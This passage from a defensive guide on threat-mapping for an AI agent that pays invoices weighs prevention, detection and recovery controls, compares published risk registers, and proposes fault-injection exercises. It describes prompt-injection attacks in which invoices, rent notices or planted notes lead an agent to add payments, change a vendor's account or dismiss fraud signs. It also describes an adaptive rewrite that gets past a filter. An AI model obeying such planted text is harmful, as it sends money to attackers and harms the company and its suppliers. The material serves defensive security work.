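where N is the number of attempts, p is the share that prevention stops, v is the money taken per success and r is the share recovered. The share that detection catches, d, has to come from attacks that have already passed prevention. A test on all attacks can give a much better figure. If the monitor catches 770 of the 900 attempts that prevention would have stopped anyway, and 30 of the other 100, its overall rate is 80%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that number to a company whose losses match the right-hand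 column.

Researchers have built attacks that would exploit this kind of shared mistake. In an example from *CoDeL* (2026), an agent reads a notice of a rent increase. The attacker leaves the genuine request to update a standing order intact and adds a small extra payment, with a plausible reason. Both banking steps look ordinary to a detector that trusts the notice and checks one step at a time. In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), the target is an agent that looks for fraudulent invoices. A planted note attributes real mismatches in bank account numbers to a change of bank, so that the agent will dismiss them. A company that used such an agent as its second layer would need to keep suppliers' explanations away from it.

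Suppose the company keeps the poor monitor but adds an independent check, a comparison with a register that the attacker hasn't influenced, and this stops 90% of the 70 remaining attacks. Seven get through, and the loss falls to 28,000 euros. If the company instead improved the monitor to stop 80% of attacks, 20 would get through.

To replace these figures with its own, a team could use the following sources:

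- **Attempts.** Count last year's emails that tried to change payment details or steer the agent. This is a minimum, because it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.
- **Prevention.** Plant attacks in a copy of the system, including some by people who have studied its defences.
- **Detection.** Run the monitor only on the planted attacks that passed prevention.
- **Loss per success.** Add up what the company usually pays a supplier between a change of account and the first complaint about a missing payment.
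- **Recovery.** Use the company's or its bank's records of past fraud.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many attacks the monitor catches. If it catches 24 of 30, its measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 61% to 92%. With the other figures unchanged, the loss would be between about 32,000 and 156,000 euros. The estimate is still useful for comparing two designs, but a finance department shouldn't treat it as a forecast.

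### What published maps leave out

OWASP has a worked example for a similar agent, one that processes employees' expense claims. It lists nine threats, which together cover all five clusters, and gives a risk and a sample attack for each. In one, an attacker keeps submitting slightly altered false claims. The agent flags them at first but gradually learns to accept them as normal. The invoice agent's payment check would resist this because its rules don't change in response to past invoices, but an alarm based on normal behaviour might not. The example includes no controls, recovery steps, owners or residual risks, though the document lists controls in its playbooks.

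*A2AS* (2025), which proposes security controls for agents, starts from almost the same attack as the chain above, an invoice with a hidden instruction to replace the vendor's account number. It matches the attack to four preventive controls: read-only access for the agent, tags that mark the invoice as outside content, instructions for the model to distrust that content, and a policy that can require a person to confirm bank details. The tags and instructions depend on how the model responds to the invoice, so a single well-written text could defeat both.

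*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a paper from Singapore, introduces the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, the broadest of these maps. Its register lists 46 risks, with recommended controls at three levels of priority. One control for payments is to let the agent propose transactions while a separate controller carries them out. The register includes poisoned memory and cascading errors but has almost nothing on recovery beyond measures such as keeping old versions of files. It doesn't name owners, although a central governance team is supposed to check what developers declare. The paper discusses residual risk only in general terms.

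The two worked cases in the same paper show how a team would shorten the register. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, then drops those below a threshold. For a hypothetical research assistant, this reduces 38 applicable risks to 10, with 17 controls. For a coding agent, it reduces 48 to 25. (The printed register has only 46 risks, so the cases presumably use another version.)

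This makes the work manageable, but it can hide the controls that matter most. In the research assistant's case, poisoned memory drops out with a likelihood of 1, partly because only an authorised owner can update the memory. That score assumes the control works. Once the risk is off the list, the team has little reason to test the control or check whether a later update has removed it. A team could avoid this by scoring each risk twice, with and without its controls.

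Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), in *6G*, propose a system in which agents help run a mobile network. Their threat table has the most complete set of columns, listing an attack surface, a control, a detection signal, a recovery step, a residual risk and a validation status for each of six threats. In the entry for prompt injection, they acknowledge that checking the format of tool calls won't catch a harmful series of permitted actions. The table has no owner column and no row for memory poisoning or for failures that spread between agents.

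| Map | Prevention | Detection | Recovery | Owner | Residual risk | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense claims example | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Invoice example with four controls | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Singapore register | Yes | Some | Very little | No | In general terms | No |
| Telephone network table | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | "Not evaluated" in every row |

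The missing owners are the easiest gap to explain, because a published map can't name a company's staff. It could still name a role.

### Coverage and strength

Critics of such tables object that they reward coverage over strength. A cell looks the same whether its control stops 99% of attacks or 9%. A team under pressure to finish will fill the empty cells with whichever controls are easiest to add, and a manager who counts full cells will think the system is improving.

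The best reply is to put a test result in each cell. For the filter on incoming email, an entry with invented numbers might read: "Stopped 46 of 50 known attacks and 20 of 50 rewritten ones; tested on 3 November with the current model." A cell without a result would be marked "not tested" and count as empty. The telephone network table has no full cells by that standard, but this is stated openly, and a reader can see what remains to be done.

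Test results can also mislead. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a filter called PIGuard that stops every fixed attack in a set of banking tasks. In one task, an attacker has hidden an instruction in a bill that the user wants to pay. The filter recognises the instruction and removes it. *AutoDojo* then rewrites the attack for the same bill, as an adaptive attacker would. Test reports should therefore specify the attack used, and someone other than the control's developer should choose it.

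Some cells can't have a success rate. A company can't have thieves move real money to measure how often its bank recovers it, but it can record how long the bank took to answer a test call or what happened in past frauds. With these limits, the reply answers most of the objection, but it makes the map much more expensive to maintain. A small company might test only the controls meant to stop an outsider's text from causing a payment.

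### Exercises that assume a control has failed

Testing a control doesn't show what happens when that control fails. To find out, staff can switch it off in a copy of the system, run an attack and see what else, if anything, stops the attack, a method engineers call fault injection. Soldani and colleagues say that most of their own recovery plans have not yet been tested this way, and measured results for agents are scarce.

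The map has 15 control cells, so a full round takes 15 exercises. Testing every pair of failures would take another 105, which is too many. The company can limit itself to pairs that rely on the same component, such as the register, the harness or the log store. Four exercises would be a good start for the invoice agent:

1. **The register is wrong.** Staff enter a false account number in the copy and send a genuine invoice. The payment check and the token will both approve it, so the exercise measures whether a clerk notices before the payment leaves.
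2. **The monitor misses everything.** Staff turn it off without telling the people on duty, and record how long it takes anyone to find the planted attack.
3. **The log store is unavailable.** Staff try to list everything the agent did that morning from the records of the bank, the mailbox and the ledger.
4. **The payment check crashes.** It should refuse every payment. Staff then check that they can still pause the agent and revoke its tokens.

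The last exercise covers a risk of failing closed. If emergency actions also have to pass the failed check, an attacker can block them by keeping the check disabled. Soldani and colleagues therefore exempt a few containment steps that staff have approved in advance, such as isolating a component or revoking a credential. The system limits how often these can run and logs each use as a serious incident.

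Staff can judge the result by comparing payment records from before and after the exercise. *GreyZone* records the existing transactions after it submits the false invoice and before it gives the assistant its task, so any new payment stands out. The company should also decide beforehand what counts as a pass, because it may otherwise be tempted to accept any outcome. For example, it could require that no payment reaches the false account and that the agent is working again within two hours.

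### When the map needs redoing

| Change | What it affects | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Paths from untrusted text to harmful actions | The diagram, the paths and every row the tool touches |
| A wider scope | Blast radius and loss per success | The paths, the limits and the loss estimate |
| A new language model | Test results that depend on a model's behaviour | Those tests, and the diagram if the model has new features |

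A new tool can weaken more controls than its description suggests. Suppose the company gives the agent a tool for updating supplier records. If the tool can write to the register, an attacker's email can get the agent to change the record that both the payment check and the payment token rely on. A team that only added the tool to the "tool abuse" row would miss this, so the team has to trace the paths again whenever it adds a tool.

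Wider scope can reopen an attack path without any new tool. For example, a ledger token that covers every supplier instead of one entry reopens the path from email to ledger to email. Raising the payment cap from 5,000 to 10,000 euros doesn't change the paths but could double the loss from each successful attack. In the illustrative calculation, the two final losses would rise to 160,000 and 560,000 euros.

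Changing the language model leaves most of the diagram the same, because the threat model already assumes that any untrusted text could lead to any permitted tool call. Test results remain valid for ordinary code, such as the payment check, but not for filters, monitors or the agent itself, even if the new model is better overall. If the new model comes with its own memory or web browsing, the team also has to redraw the diagram. A hosted agent's model can change overnight, so the company's contract should require the supplier to announce model changes.

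Khoo and colleagues also recommend reviewing the register regularly. A scheduled review can reveal changes that nobody thought to report, such as another department's agent starting to read the supplier memory.
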